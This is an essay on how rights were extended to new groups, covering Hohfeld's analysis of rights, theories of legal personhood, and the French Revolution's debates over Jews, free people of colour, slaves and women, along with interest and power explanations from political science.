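# How rights were extended to new groups and what drove each extension

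## Rights, legal persons and what counts as an extension

Over roughly the past 250 years, legislatures and courts have given enslaved people, men without property, women and racial minorities rights that only a few people used to hold. They have also given rights to companies and, in some places, to animals and rivers. Historians, philosophers and lawyers disagree about why. One kind of explanation is that people already accepted a principle that covered the excluded group, and eventually admitted that it did. The other is that those who granted the right stood to gain by it, or that those who demanded it could make refusing worse for them than agreeing. Both explanations can be true of the same change, which is a large part of why the subject is hard.

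It is also hard because "right" is a word for several different things, and a group can gain one of them without the others.

### The four parts of a right

The American law professor Hohfeld (1913) complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* that lawyers and judges used the word "right" for four different legal relations and switched between them without noticing. He distinguished the four by what each implies for someone else. Philosophers now call them the four "incidents".

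A *claim*, now usually called a claim-right, puts a duty on another person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), an employee has a claim to wages, which means the employer has a duty to the employee to pay them. A claim can also put a duty on everyone else, as a person's right not to be hit does. Hohfeld thought only claims should be called "rights" in the strict sense, and proposed "claim" as a synonym.

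A *liberty*, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is only the absence of a duty. Someone walking on a beach is at liberty to pick up a shell because they have no duty to leave it there. But nobody else has a duty to leave the shell for them, so another walker may take it first.

A *power* is the ability to change somebody's legal position, including one's own. A householder who invites a neighbour in uses a power, because the invitation ends the neighbour's duty to stay out. Hohfeld's examples are more commercial. If A posts a letter offering B a piece of land for $10,000, B can bind them both by posting an acceptance. If the land is worth $15,000, the power alone seems to be worth about $5,000 to B.

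A person has an *immunity* when someone else lacks such a power over them. If an incoming government cannot dismiss a civil servant, the civil servant has an immunity against that government.

The difference between a liberty and a claim is the easiest to miss. Hohfeld illustrated it with a shrimp salad whose owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but don't promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody by eating it, but he has no grounds for complaint if an owner grips the dish so hard that he can't get at the food. Similarly, people who are free to vote but have no claim against those who block the way to the polling place have much less than the right to vote as most of us understand it.

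Immunities matter because they make a claim harder to take away. A legislature can usually withdraw a claim that an earlier legislature granted by ordinary statute. If a constitution grants the claim, the group also has an immunity against the ordinary legislature, at least until someone amends the constitution.

A power in this sense is a legal ability, unrelated to force. Political historians also use the word for a group's ability to punish those who refuse its demands, through revolt, strikes, war or votes. A group can have a lot of this kind of power without having any legal powers.

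### Who can hold a right

Not all of these relations are rights in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: a city council has no power to award you a pension, so you technically have an immunity against its awarding you one, but it would be odd to call that a right. Philosophers have two main proposals for what distinguishes the relations that are rights.

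On the choice theory (also called the will theory), a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". On the interest theory, a right protects something that is good for its holder. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), Kurki compares the two using the example of Maria, who owes Ali money. A choice theorist holds that Ali has a right because he can demand payment or waive the debt. An interest theorist holds that he has one because getting the money is typically good for him. Both theories lead to the same conclusion about Ali, and about a great many other dealings between adults.

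The two theories disagree about infants, animals and adults in a coma, none of whom can demand that others fulfil a duty or release them from it. On the choice theory, such beings cannot have rights. Hart more or less accepted this, and suggested that talk of rights for babies or animals was perhaps an "idle use" of the expression. Neil MacCormick, in a 1976 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*, thought it refuted the theory. He started from a claim that seemed barely contestable, that every child has a right to care and nurture from birth, and argued that a theory of rights that cannot make sense of this right has failed.

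A choice theorist can reply that adults do have a duty to feed and protect the child, and that the only dispute is whether "right" is a helpful name for the child's side of it. The dispute is therefore partly verbal. But the choice theory also excludes any right that its holder cannot give up, and the standard example is the right not to be enslaved. That is a problem for a theory of rights and a more serious one for a history of them. Some choice theorists answer the point about infants by saying that parents exercise control on the infant's behalf, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they struggle to explain without circularity what it means to control a duty on another's behalf.

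The interest theory also has counterexamples. You may have a strong interest in the lottery paying your spouse for a winning ticket, but you have no right that it do so. And some rights seem to exist for the benefit of people other than the holder. Joseph Raz, the most cited interest theorist, conceded that a journalist's right to protect sources rests on the public's interest in independent media. Frances Kamm objected that the journalist's own interest is then not enough to create the duty, although Raz's definition requires it to be. The example matters to the history of rights because a legislature may well give one group a right for the benefit of another.

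Whether a law counts as extending rights depends partly on which theory of rights one accepts. On the choice theory, a statute against beating horses creates duties but gives horses no rights, and a court that later denies a horse some right isn't excluding it from anything it could have held. On the interest theory, the same statute may already have given horses a right, perhaps without the legislature intending it. Kurki thinks existing animal protection laws quite straightforwardly create modest rights of this kind. The interest theory is more useful for studying extensions because it doesn't rule out infants and animals in advance, though that doesn't prove it true.

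In the interest theory, an "interest" is whatever is good for the right-holder. But when historians write that a governing party had an interest in widening the vote, they mean that the party expected to gain money, seats or reputation.

### Moral status, legal personhood and political equality

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, regardless of the law. Kant argued against cruelty to animals on the ground that it might train people to be cruel to each other. This argument gives animals no moral status, because it objects to cruelty only for the sake of humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, most non-philosophers hold that every human infant has the highest degree of moral status and that most animals have less. The entry concludes that no existing theory has fully justified this combination. Many animals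 seem to have whatever traits infants have, and infants also lack most of the traits that animals lack.

A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, whether or not it is human. *Political equality* is an equal share in choosing public officials and holding office. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Rights*, writers on law until the middle of the twentieth century usually distinguished civil rights from political rights. Civil rights included owning property, making contracts and getting a fair hearing in court. Political rights were the rights to vote and hold office, which these writers reserved for adult men. A woman could therefore be a citizen with civil rights but no political rights.

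| | Moral status | Legal personhood | Political equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn | Yes | Yes | No |
| A company | No | Yes | No |
| An adult citizen without the vote | Yes | Yes | No |

The company is an unusual case because it can own a warehouse and sue over a broken contract, yet it's hard to see what it would mean to wrong the company itself if everyone connected with it had come out well. Its employees and shareholders certainly matter morally. *Moral Status*, published by Cambridge University Press, ties moral status to having interests, which explains why paintings and cars lack moral status. Some philosophers count organised groups as persons of a sort, but Kurki notes that Christian List and Philip Pettit, who defend that view, do not argue that such groups matter morally.

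The newborn and the voteless adult have identical rows, but hardly anyone thinks it unjust that newborns can't vote. The difference lies in the excluding ground, the reason people give for denying a group a right that others hold. The ground for excluding newborns is that they cannot understand or make a political choice. This is true of newborns, but people have given much the same ground for excluding adults, for whom it was false.

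### Personhood in parts

The table's middle column oversimplifies legal personhood, which is not all or nothing. Kurki calls the usual account the Orthodox View. In one of its several versions, anything that holds even one legal right or duty is a legal person, and everything else is a thing. This version is simple, but it fits poorly with the people a history of rights is about. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War were property, yet courts could try them for crimes and they could appeal their convictions. The English doctrine of coverture merged much of a wife's legal identity into her husband's. He took her movable goods outright, but he needed her agreement to dispose of her land.

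Kurki proposes treating legal personhood as a bundle, much as many lawyers treat ownership. Some of its contents are passive, meaning the holder has them without doing anything. These include protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, a bar on being owned, and standing, which is the right to bring a case before a court. In Kurki's examples, an infant has all of these, though an adult has to act for her. A grown woman also has the active contents, so she can make her own contracts and courts can hold her responsible for what she does.

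Someone can have some of the rights of a legal person without the others. Kurki imagines someone called Solveig who can own property and sign contracts but whom anybody may hit or kill without consequence. In real law, medieval outlaws in England and Sweden lost their rights, but nobody could own them, so they were neither persons nor things.

The bundle account leaves the boundary of legal personhood vague, since no fixed number of rights turns a being into a legal person. Raffael Fasel has suggested a firmer boundary that counts only those who hold *fundamental* rights as legal persons. The vagueness matters little for historical purposes. Women in many Western countries moved towards full legal personhood by degrees, and it is usually more informative to ask which part of the bundle a given statute added than whether its beneficiaries had yet become persons.

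### Extensions, reversals and rights on paper

An *extension* is a legal change that gives a group a particular right it lacked. If a group gains legal standing in one decade and the vote in another, those are two extensions, and they may have had different causes. A change in public opinion does not count as an extension until a court or legislature acts on it. A legislature can also extend a right to people whom most of the public still despises.

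A *reversal* is the loss, in law or in practice, of a right that a group had gained. A group can lose a right in practice because officials can make it ineffective without repealing it. Carl Wellman, in a 1975 essay in Nino's collection, called what remains a "paper" right, as opposed to a "real" one. He held that a right is real only insofar as it functions in the actions of a legal system's officials.

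Wellman's example, the right to vote that the US Constitution gives Black citizens, contains all four of Hohfeld's relations. Black citizens have a liberty to register and cast a ballot, a claim that officials and private citizens not interfere, a power to obtain a court order against those who do, and an immunity against laws that arbitrarily take the vote away. Wellman argued that the power was the weak part, because citizens who went to court on their own could not protect the vote. In the Voting Rights Act, Congress gave the attorney general the power to sue on their behalf. Wellman counted this as a change to the structure of the right itself, since it moved a crucial role from people who could not make the right effective to an official who could.

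Enforcing rights also costs money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that enforcing a right against assault, which takes police and courts, may require more resources than providing welfare payments, even though people can respect the first right simply by not assaulting anyone. It adds that voting rights need public money and a good deal of government action. A government can therefore grant a right and decline to fund it. When that happens, the grant alone is fairly weak evidence of what the government believed or feared. When a right became law and when people could use it need separate explanations.

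The implications of this history for groups still without rights depend on why people extended rights in each case. If they acted mainly on principles they already held, the record gives some support to the idea that moral reasoning makes progress. It might even be a guide to value extrapolation, which means working out what people would value if they knew more and reasoned better. If they acted mainly because they stood to gain or were under pressure, the record is mostly about bargaining and offers little hope to a group with nothing to bargain with. The reasons may also differ from case to case. If so, the overall direction of the last 250 years is little guide to the prospects of a group still without rights, which depend on which earlier groups it resembles.

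## The claim that rights extend by their own logic

The case for principle as the cause of extensions rests on an argument from consistency. For a group A that holds a right and a group B that lacks it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Group A holds right R because it has some feature F.
2. Group B also has F.
3. No relevant difference separates the two groups.
4. So group B should hold R.
5. People who see this come to grant R to group B.

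Suppose a town lets its Catholic men vote because they live there and pay taxes. Its Protestant men also live there and pay taxes, and religion has no bearing on either reason. So the Protestants should have the vote too, and a council that notices this will sooner or later give it to them.

The first four steps are a justification, and they could be sound in a country where nobody ever acted on them. Only the fifth is a claim about history. Those who accept it think extensions have an *internal logic*, meaning that they came about because an accepted principle already covered the excluded group. The first four steps can be sound even if the fifth is false. For example, the council might have given Protestants the vote because it wanted their money for a bridge. Most of us now think the first four steps are sound for religious minorities, slaves and women, which makes it easy to assume that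 they also explain why these groups got their rights.

### Adams, Tocqueville and Singer

John Adams used an early version of this argument to oppose extending the vote. In May 1776 James Sullivan of Massachusetts wrote to a fellow politician that laws bind the poor as much as the rich, so everyone bound by them should have a say in making them. The colony denied the vote to men whose estates brought in less than forty shillings a year. Adams replied to Sullivan on 26 May, agreeing that in theory the consent of the people was the only moral foundation of government, but asking how far Sullivan meant to take this. He wrote that people excluded women because domestic life kept them from public business, and children because they had no judgement or will of their own. Adams thought that men without property were just as ignorant of public affairs and voted as some richer man told them to. He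 warned that anyone who admitted them would therefore have to admit women and children, and that "There will be no End of it."

Adams's reasoning is quite good. Sullivan accepted dependence on others as a reason to deny people the vote, and Adams pointed out that this reason applied to more people than Sullivan had noticed. Such an argument can show that two groups should be treated alike, but something else has to settle whether to include or exclude both. Consistency gives someone who is certain that women should not vote a reason to refuse poor men, and it gives someone who is certain that poor men should vote a reason to admit women.

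Sullivan hadn't mentioned women. The editors of Adams's papers suggest that Adams mentioned them because his wife, Abigail, had more than once raised the subject in her letters, asking men to give up some of their power over women. Adams also expected the new claims to come from the people who were excluded, not from legislators studying their own principles.

Sixty years later the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville stated the same forecast as a law of history. He argued in *Democracy in America* that once a nation begins to alter the qualification for voting, it will eventually abolish it. He explained this more by political strength than by logic. Each concession strengthens the democratic side, which then demands more. As more people qualify, those who still don't resent the rule more. The American upper classes, who could no longer resist, competed for the people's goodwill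 by voting for laws that damaged their own position. We would expect much the same sequence from Tocqueville's account as from the internal logic of rights, with one group following another until few remain excluded, so we can't tell from the sequence alone which explanation is right.

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gave the fullest defence of the idea that reasoning itself widens the circle of moral concern. He compared reasoning to an escalator because people who step on cannot know in advance where they will get off. Early humans who counted by cutting notches in sticks had no idea that counting would lead to square roots and calculus. Singer suggested that ethics began just as modestly, when members of a group had to justify their conduct to each other. A woman who says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers has to explain the difference,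 and "because it benefits me" will not satisfy the others. Once people reject that answer within their group, they have trouble accepting "because it benefits my society" as a reason for ignoring foreigners. Singer extended the same reasoning to every animal that can feel pleasure or pain.

This argument has a gap, because a reason can be impartial in form and still support an unequal rule. In one of Singer's own examples, a warrior claims extra nuts because he fights well, and anyone who fought as well would get as many. "Only men may vote" is impartial in the same thin sense, and Singer accepted that customs can treat individuals impartially while oppressing women or the poor. To exclude such rules he needed a further principle, that everyone's similar interests count equally. He argued that no rival principle withstands questioning, because each turns out to be either a means to everyone's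 interests or only somebody's preference. But this is a substantive moral theory, which a legislator can reject without contradiction.

Singer admitted that his account of the origins of ethics was partly speculation. One of his later examples is a French law under which the state confiscated the property of foreigners who died in France. The revolutionary assembly abolished it in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code soon limited the exemption to citizens of countries that treated the French equally well, and France dropped this condition in 1819. Singer counted the episode as a victory for reason, though a government that wanted foreigners to invest in France would also have had grounds to end the confiscations.

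His other example has a clearer mechanism. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) described how public debate was putting white Americans' racial attitudes under strain. People can hold a general belief in equality alongside a particular prejudice if nobody makes them compare the two. In an argument, an opponent will point out the conflict, and the general belief has the advantage because everyone involved already claims to hold it. This is the best account available of how people might get from the fourth step to the fifth. The process requires open discussion and someone with a reason to point out the inconsistency.

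Singer also quoted Marx's observation that each new ruling class has to present its own interest as everyone's interest. Marx thought this universal language disguised class interest, and Singer replied that the end result is the same. That may be enough for a moral philosopher, but anyone explaining why rights were extended needs to know whether the principle caused the extensions or only disguised the interests behind them.

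### The French Revolution as a test

The French Revolution is the obvious place to look. In August 1789 the National Assembly adopted the Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen, whose first article reads "Men are born and remain free and equal in rights". One national legislature after another then had to decide, group by group, whom this covered. The historian Lynn Hunt (2007), in *Inventing Human Rights*, concluded from their debates that rights have an "inner logic". Deputies found some groups easier to imagine as citizens than others. Once they discussed a group high on this scale of "conceivability", similar groups lower down were bound to come up as well. These are the main decisions in her account:

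| Date | Group | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 1789 | Protestant men, actors, executioners | Equal political rights |
| January 1790 | Jewish men of the southern communities | Political rights confirmed |
| 15 May 1791 | Free men of colour with two free parents | Political rights |
| 24 September 1791 | The same men | Rights withdrawn |
| 27 September 1791 | All Jewish men | Equal political rights |
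| 4 April 1792 | Free men of colour generally | Political rights |
| 10 August 1792 | Men in France, except servants and the unemployed | The vote |
| 4 February 1794 | Slaves in the colonies | Freedom and citizenship |
| 1802 | Former slaves | Slavery restored, except where resistance succeeded |

The first debate fits Hunt's description well. In October 1789 the deputies set voting conditions based on nationality, age, residence and tax, and excluded domestic servants, but did not mention religion. In December a deputy called Brunet de Latuque complained that local officials were leaving non-Catholics off the voting lists. He meant Protestants, but the term also covered Jews. Two days later the liberal nobleman Clermont-Tonnerre took up the Jews' case, along with those of actors and executioners, in his *Speech on Religious Minorities and Questionable Professions*.

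In each case he offered the Assembly a choice between consistent positions. He argued that the law could not reasonably treat executioners as infamous when it ordered the executions, and that France should either ban plays or stop dishonouring actors. On religion he saw "no middle way". The deputies could either establish a national church and strike religious freedom from the Declaration, or stop excluding people who used that freedom.

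The conservative cleric Abbé Maury, in his *Speech* in the same debate, answered the appeal to consistency by denying that the cases were alike. Jews, he said, were a nation with its own laws, and could no more become French without naturalisation than the English or the Danes could. He also reminded the deputies that they had themselves excluded servants from office. He then appealed to fear, warning that Jewish lenders would soon own half of Alsace and that popular hatred would explode. He supported the Protestants, who in his view already had the same rights as everyone else.

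The next day the Assembly admitted the Protestants and the two professions but put off the question of the Jews. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *French Revolution*, even the comte de Mirabeau, one of the Jews' chief supporters, moved for the delay because he saw that he lacked the votes.

A month later the Jews of Bordeaux and other southern cities petitioned, arguing that they already took part in local politics. Talleyrand, then a bishop, argued that the Assembly would only be confirming rights they already had. Deputies from Alsace objected that an exception for some Jews would soon become an exception for all. They lost by 374 votes to 224, and within two years the exception was extended to all Jews, as they had predicted. In September 1791 the deputy Adrien Duport moved to end the delay. In a speech that The Jerusalem Post's *On this day French Jews given full rights under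 the law* reprints, he said that freedom of worship allowed no distinction of political rights by creed, and that men of every other sect, including Muslims, already had those rights.

The admission of French Jews to citizenship is about as close to a pure argument from consistency as the history of rights provides. France had roughly 40,000 Jews, who threatened no revolt and commanded few votes. Communities drew up thousands of lists of grievances in the spring of 1789, and Hunt counts eight that asked for equal rights for Jews, so the deputies were not following public opinion. The state did get something in return, because the National Assembly's *Admission of Jews to Rights of Citizenship* treated a Jewish man's civic oath as giving up the privileges his community had negotiated with the crown, including its own courts. But it's hard to believe that politicians unpersuaded by the argument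 would have thought this worth the trouble.

Self-interest is easier to find in the delay over Jewish rights, which the introduction to *A Petition to the National Assembly from Leaders of Jewish Communities* blames on prejudice and fear of Jewish economic competition. The vote for Protestant rights may also have been less principled than it looks. Hunt reports the historian Timothy Tackett's view that moderates joined the left because they had grown tired of the right's obstruction. She answers that Maury, Tackett's main example of an obstructionist, backed the Protestants himself. Twenty-four Protestants already sat in the Assembly, which must have made it awkward to deny Protestants the vote.

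Hunt's scale of conceivability also has a weakness. If we rank groups by how soon the deputies admitted them, the scale will fit any order. Hunt does offer some independent evidence, such as the index to the parliamentary records for 1789 to 1791, which shows at least seventeen direct discussions of Jews and only two entries for women. But a group may be hard to imagine as citizens because including it would harm existing interests, in which case the scale partly measures those interests.

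On 24 September 1791 the French National Assembly took political rights away from free men of colour in the colonies, and on the 27th it gave them to Jews. The deputies' views on human equality can hardly have changed in three days. They treated the two groups differently because the colonies made France rich, and that wealth depended on slavery.

### Saint-Domingue

The deputies had seen early what their principle implied for the colonies. In March 1790 Barnave, in his *Speech for the Colonial Committee of the National Assembly*, proposed to exempt the colonies from the constitution, and therefore from the Declaration. He cited differences in climate, customs and products. The exemption was meant to protect a large part of France's commercial wealth, and the Assembly agreed to it almost without debate.

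Excluded groups can also claim rights for themselves without extending the argument to others. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, free people of colour owned a third of the plantations and a quarter of the slaves. Vincent Ogé, one of their delegates in Paris, asked the white planters for equality, arguing that men like him would help control the slaves. The planters refused. In 1790 Ogé led a revolt, and the authorities broke him on the wheel. French abolitionists then won a decree in May 1791 that granted equality to some free people of colour. In August the slaves revolted, 10,000 of them by the end of the month, and the deputies cancelled the decree.

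The deputies changed their minds again in April 1792, when the revolt had made free men of colour valuable as allies. The deputy Armand-Guy Kersaint argued that those who owned property would side with the Assembly against both the planters and the slaves. By the summer of 1793 France was at war with Britain and Spain in the Caribbean, the planters were courting the British, and Spain was promising freedom to rebels who joined its forces. Two French commissioners responded by freeing slaves who would fight for the republic, then their families, then all the slaves in entire provinces. In February 1794 the legislature in Paris abolished slavery in every French colony.

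Samuel Moyn, a historian of human rights, took this as evidence against Hunt when he reviewed her book in *The Nation*. He complained that the protagonists of her story are not people but rights, which "creep", "gather momentum" and have a "bulldozer force". In Haiti the cascade did not happen by itself, and the rebels had to force it through violence. He added that the rebels mainly wanted to control their own fate, and that most anticolonial movements of the twentieth century had little use for the language of human rights. The political scientist Bronwyn Leebaw (2008), in a review of *Inventing Human Rights*, made a similar complaint, that in Hunt's phrasing the gap between promise and reality seems to close by itself.

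The criticism of Hunt's language is fair, but her book already answers the substance of it. Hunt asks whether abolition in 1794 was an act of pure altruism, and replies "Hardly." She argues that declarations gave the excluded something to demand, in words that the people refusing them had already endorsed. The Jews of Paris petitioned for citizenship in the same month as the Declaration. The commissioners' decree for northern Saint-Domingue opened with the Declaration's first article, and Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who came to lead the revolt, announced in 1793 that he wanted liberty and equality to reign there. The planters' deputies had seen the danger from the start, and secretly told their friends at home to seize any writing that contained the word "liberty".

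Hunt's best evidence is the comparison with Britain and Spain, which were fighting over the same island and also needed soldiers, but offered freedom only piecemeal, to those who came over to their side. France freed everyone and made them citizens. This suggests that the Declaration affected what the French were willing to offer, though the comparison isn't clean, because the British could hope for the planters' support and the French had largely lost it. Hunt goes too far when she says that abolition in 1794 would have remained "inconceivable" without the Declaration, since slaves had fought for their freedom long before any assembly declared the rights of man.

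The events of 1802 are harder for her to explain. During a pause in the European war, Napoleon sent armies to the Caribbean to restore slavery. In Guadeloupe the campaign killed or deported a tenth of the population, and slavery lasted there until 1848. In Saint-Domingue the former slaves fought on, yellow fever destroyed much of the French army, and the survivors withdrew. The former slaves then founded Haiti, whose example later figured in British arguments over abolition. Both colonies had come under the same Declaration and the same decree of 1794, but the former slaves kept their freedom only where they won the war. The Declaration probably shaped what people asked for and how the deputies justified granting it, but it offered little protection once a government decided to take those rights back.

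### The refusal of women

Several people in France argued publicly for women's rights during the Revolution. In July 1790 the philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the argument in almost the form set out above. He wrote that men have rights because they can feel, acquire moral ideas and reason about them, and that women have the same rights because they can do the same. Either all human beings have equal rights, he argued, or none has any. In September 1791 the playwright Olympe de Gouges rewrote the Declaration to include women. In April 1793 a deputy urged the legislature to give up the prejudice of sex as it had given up the prejudice of colour.

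The deputies refused, and six months later they banned women's political clubs. They had granted women equal inheritance and equal access to divorce, so they could change women's position when they wanted to. French women did not get the vote until 1944.

Hunt writes that the promise of rights can be suppressed or go unfulfilled, "but it does not die". That seems right as a description of what later campaigners drew on. But as a causal claim it sets no time limit, so no refusal to extend rights could count against it. A delay of a century and a half for half the population is long enough for other causes to have played a part.

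The case also raises a difficulty for Hunt's account of why people came to see strangers as equals. She gives much of the credit to eighteenth-century novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa* and Rousseau's *Julie*, which taught readers to identify with the characters. Leebaw points out that these characters were women, who did not get the rights. David Bell, in the *London Review of Books*, defends Hunt against some of Moyn's criticism but asks about people who read no novels. He found a speech on equal rights delivered in local dialect in 1790 to National Guardsmen in Toulouse, many of whom probably spoke no standard French. Such men may have learned more about equality from joining a crowd or putting on a uniform than from novels.

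### How to refuse without contradiction

The deputies who voted against women were not necessarily being illogical, because each of the first four steps leaves room for a consistent refusal.

People who agree that a group has a right may disagree about why. Condorcet thought voters had their rights because they could reason. The abbé Sieyès, a leading constitutional theorist of the Revolution, compared voters to shareholders, who have a say because they contribute to the enterprise. On Sieyès's view, a poor man has no claim, however well he reasons, but a woman who pays taxes would seem to have a good one. Edmund Burke, the Revolution's best-known British critic, held that rights work only when they grow out of a nation's own history. If so, outsiders can't claim rights by pointing to a feature they share with the people who have them. The Declaration's vagueness helped excluded groups here,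 Hunt notes, because it spoke of "men" and left the qualifications for later.

People can also deny that the excluded group has the feature. The spokesman who proposed banning the women's clubs said that women were not generally capable of elevated thoughts. Over the following years the physiologist Pierre Cabanis gave this view a medical basis by claiming that women had weaker muscle fibres and more delicate brain matter. Doctrines of race developed in a similar way. Eighteenth-century writers had ranked peoples by how civilised they were, but assumed that all of them would eventually become civilised. In 1817 the naturalist Georges Cuvier wrote of "certain intrinsic causes" that had halted the development of some races, and in the 1850s Arthur de Gobineau argued that a permanent hierarchy of races explained all history.

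Hunt thinks the rights of man helped to produce these theories. As long as everyone accepted hierarchy, custom was enough to justify excluding people. After 1789 anyone who wanted to keep men above women, or whites above Black people, needed an argument that applied to human nature everywhere, and biology seemed to supply one. If she is right, the demand for consistency led some people to include new groups and others to invent better justifications for excluding them. The Declaration was only one of several causes, since by her own account racial theory took its full form after 1850, when European empires were growing and mass politics was making equality a more immediate threat.

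Such grounds for exclusion can be tested, at least in principle, but the exclusion itself tends to hide the evidence. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that nobody knew what women were like by nature, because everyone had seen them only in the position society gave them. Women whom law and custom kept from education, for example, could easily look as if they had no use for it.

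A third way to refuse an extension is to grant that both groups have the feature but cite some other difference between them. Maury did this when he called the Jews a nation, and Barnave did it when he cited the climate of the colonies.

Finally, a legislature can treat two groups consistently by taking the right away from the group that has it. Clermont-Tonnerre offered the deputies this option when he told them to admit the Jews or erase religious freedom from the Declaration. He plainly expected them to find it unthinkable, but governments have done such things. Napoleon kept equality before the law and cut back freedom of speech for everybody, on the theory that the masses cared about equality and only a few people needed liberty. In 1816 the restored monarchy abolished divorce for husbands and wives alike. Anyone who explains an extension by the force of consistency therefore also has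 to explain why the people in charge didn't choose one of these easier ways of being consistent.

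## Interest and power as causes, and how to tell them from argument

The people in charge may have extended a right because every way of refusing it would have done them too much harm, which is an explanation from *power*, or because they expected to gain by granting it, which is an explanation from *interest*. The two can be hard to separate, since avoiding a strike is also a kind of gain. As a rough test, power is the better explanation if refusing would have left them worse off than before, and interest is the better one if they would only have missed a gain.

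### Briffault's claim

In *The Making of Humanity*, the surgeon and anthropologist Robert Briffault gave an extreme version of the explanation from power. Writing while the League of Nations was still a plan, he held that every human right had been "wrested by actual physical force from the grasp of the holders of power". Part of his reasoning was that people who rule others come to believe they rule rightly, and their opinion becomes the accepted morality, so he expected nothing from the consciences of the powerful. He also thought that people begin to pity the victims of a practice only after someone has stopped it. For example, the diarist John Evelyn watched a suspected thief being tortured in Paris in 1651, found it "uncomfortable", and was moved only to reflect on Christ's sufferings on the cross.

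Because this claim covers every case, it would be refuted by a single right extended to people who could not have forced the change and had no ally who could. The Jews of revolutionary France come close to being such a case, and Briffault himself gives another. He says that the persecution of witches ended because people stopped believing in witchcraft, without a single moral protest. If so, the women at risk became safer without anyone forcing the change. A defender could widen the meaning of "force" to include bad publicity and uneasy consciences, but then no case could count against the claim.

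The rest of Briffault's argument is more careful. He thought suffering alone does not make people revolt. By his account, Spaniards around 1700 were even worse off than the French just before their revolution. Villagers fled from the tax collectors, and the king's household troops begged for food. Yet when foreign armies invaded, the same villagers brought the king their money and peasants fought for him. Briffault thought the French revolted because their writers had first discredited the beliefs that supported the monarchy. Interest then gave people a motive, and in time many of them came to value the principle for its own sake. On this version, argument is necessary but rarely enough. This is much more plausible than the slogan about physical force, and refuting it would take a different kind of case, such as a successful revolt by people who had never questioned their rulers' right to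 rule.

### What the granting party might want

Political scientists have proposed more specific explanations, mostly for the extension of the vote. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) worked out what evidence several of these explanations predict and looked for it in 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015.

Rulers who fear revolt may share power to avoid losing all of it, an idea that the economists Acemoglu and Robinson turned into a formal model. Riots followed by reform confirm this explanation only if the riots changed what the elite believed about the danger and that belief brought about the reform, the chain Aidt and Franck (2015) describe. A related but milder explanation is deadlock, in which two sides who can't defeat each other agree on rules for living together. Of the explanations Treisman tested, deadlock fitted the most cases, between 12 and 24 percent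 depending on how one defines democratisation.

Rulers who need soldiers may also offer political rights in return for service. The evidence for this is mixed. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used worldwide data on voting rights and found that the size of the military made no difference. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found some evidence that war triggered reform in Europe between 1820 and 1938. Przeworski also found that countries were less likely to lower the voting age before a war and much more likely to do so afterwards. This timing fits better with governments trying to prevent unrest among returning soldiers than with governments trying to attract recruits.

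A shortage of workers can have a similar effect. The short version of *What Helped the Voiceless?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer who disclaims any training as a historian, gives the example of American frontier states, which competed for settlers and widened the vote early. The essay also gives an example of economic gain, in which British plantation owners supported diplomatic efforts to stop rival plantations from importing slaves.

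Parties sometimes give the vote to people they expect to support them. *Women & the Vote* (Teele, 2020) gives this explanation for the many countries where women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. A government may also extend rights because it wants to be admired abroad or because other countries threaten it with sanctions, as they did South Africa under apartheid.

### Five tests and an invented strike

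Suppose 30,000 foreigners live in a port city, where they pay local taxes but cannot vote for the council. For ten years a newspaper has argued that taxpayers should have a say, and the council has twice rejected the idea. In March the dockers, most of them foreign, go on strike. Three weeks later, with ships turning away, the council gives the local vote to foreigners who have held an employment contract for three years. The mayor, who belongs to the Harbour Party, explains that people who pay for the city should help run it.

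The mayor's speech is weak evidence of why the council acted. Crawford points out in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) that even people who use brute force argue that it was necessary or wise. She still thinks such arguments can matter, since coercing people for long takes a lot of resources and even strong states need others to go along with them. But we would expect speakers to cite a principle whatever the cause, so we need other evidence.

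| Test | Argument predicts | Interest predicts | Power predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: what changed just before? | A new argument, or a new audience for an old one | A new chance of gain | A new threat |
| Cost: did the granting party expect to lose? | Possibly, and it went ahead anyway | No, it expected a gain | Yes, but less than by refusing |
| Pressure: could the excluded group make refusal costly? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily, but the group was useful | Yes, or its allies could |
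| Selectivity: whom did the law leave out, though the same argument covered them? | Nobody, or nobody for long | People who offered no gain | People who posed no threat |
| Durability: did the right survive when the pressure ended? | Yes | Only while it still paid | Only while the group kept some leverage |

In the city, the timing suggests that the strike was the cause, since the argument was ten years old and the strike three weeks old. But rising rents might have caused both the strike and a wave of sympathy for the foreigners. Aidt and Jensen had the same difficulty with unrest and voting reform, so they looked at revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which a country's own politics are less likely to have caused. They found that these events also made reform more likely. Another difficulty is that strikes that came before reforms are easier to remember than the rest. Democratic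 Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes the objection that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. If the dockers had struck four times before and won nothing, something besides the strike must have changed in March. An outside shock can also start the argument itself. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown holds that the American Revolution did this for the British campaign against the slave trade.

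If the new voters back the Harbour Party's rivals and it loses the next election, the loss is poor evidence that the party acted on principle, because it may have misjudged the voters. Treisman found that rulers' mistakes probably contributed to between 67 and 85 percent of democratisations, whereas theories in which rulers chose democracy deliberately fitted between 22 and 39 percent. Some rulers called elections that they expected to win. Others made small concessions to strengthen the regime and found that they couldn't stop there. The exact figures are open to dispute, because Treisman had to judge what each ruler could have done instead and studied only cases in which democracy did arrive. But even if he is wrong about half of the mistakes, they would still be common enough that a loss doesn't show principle.

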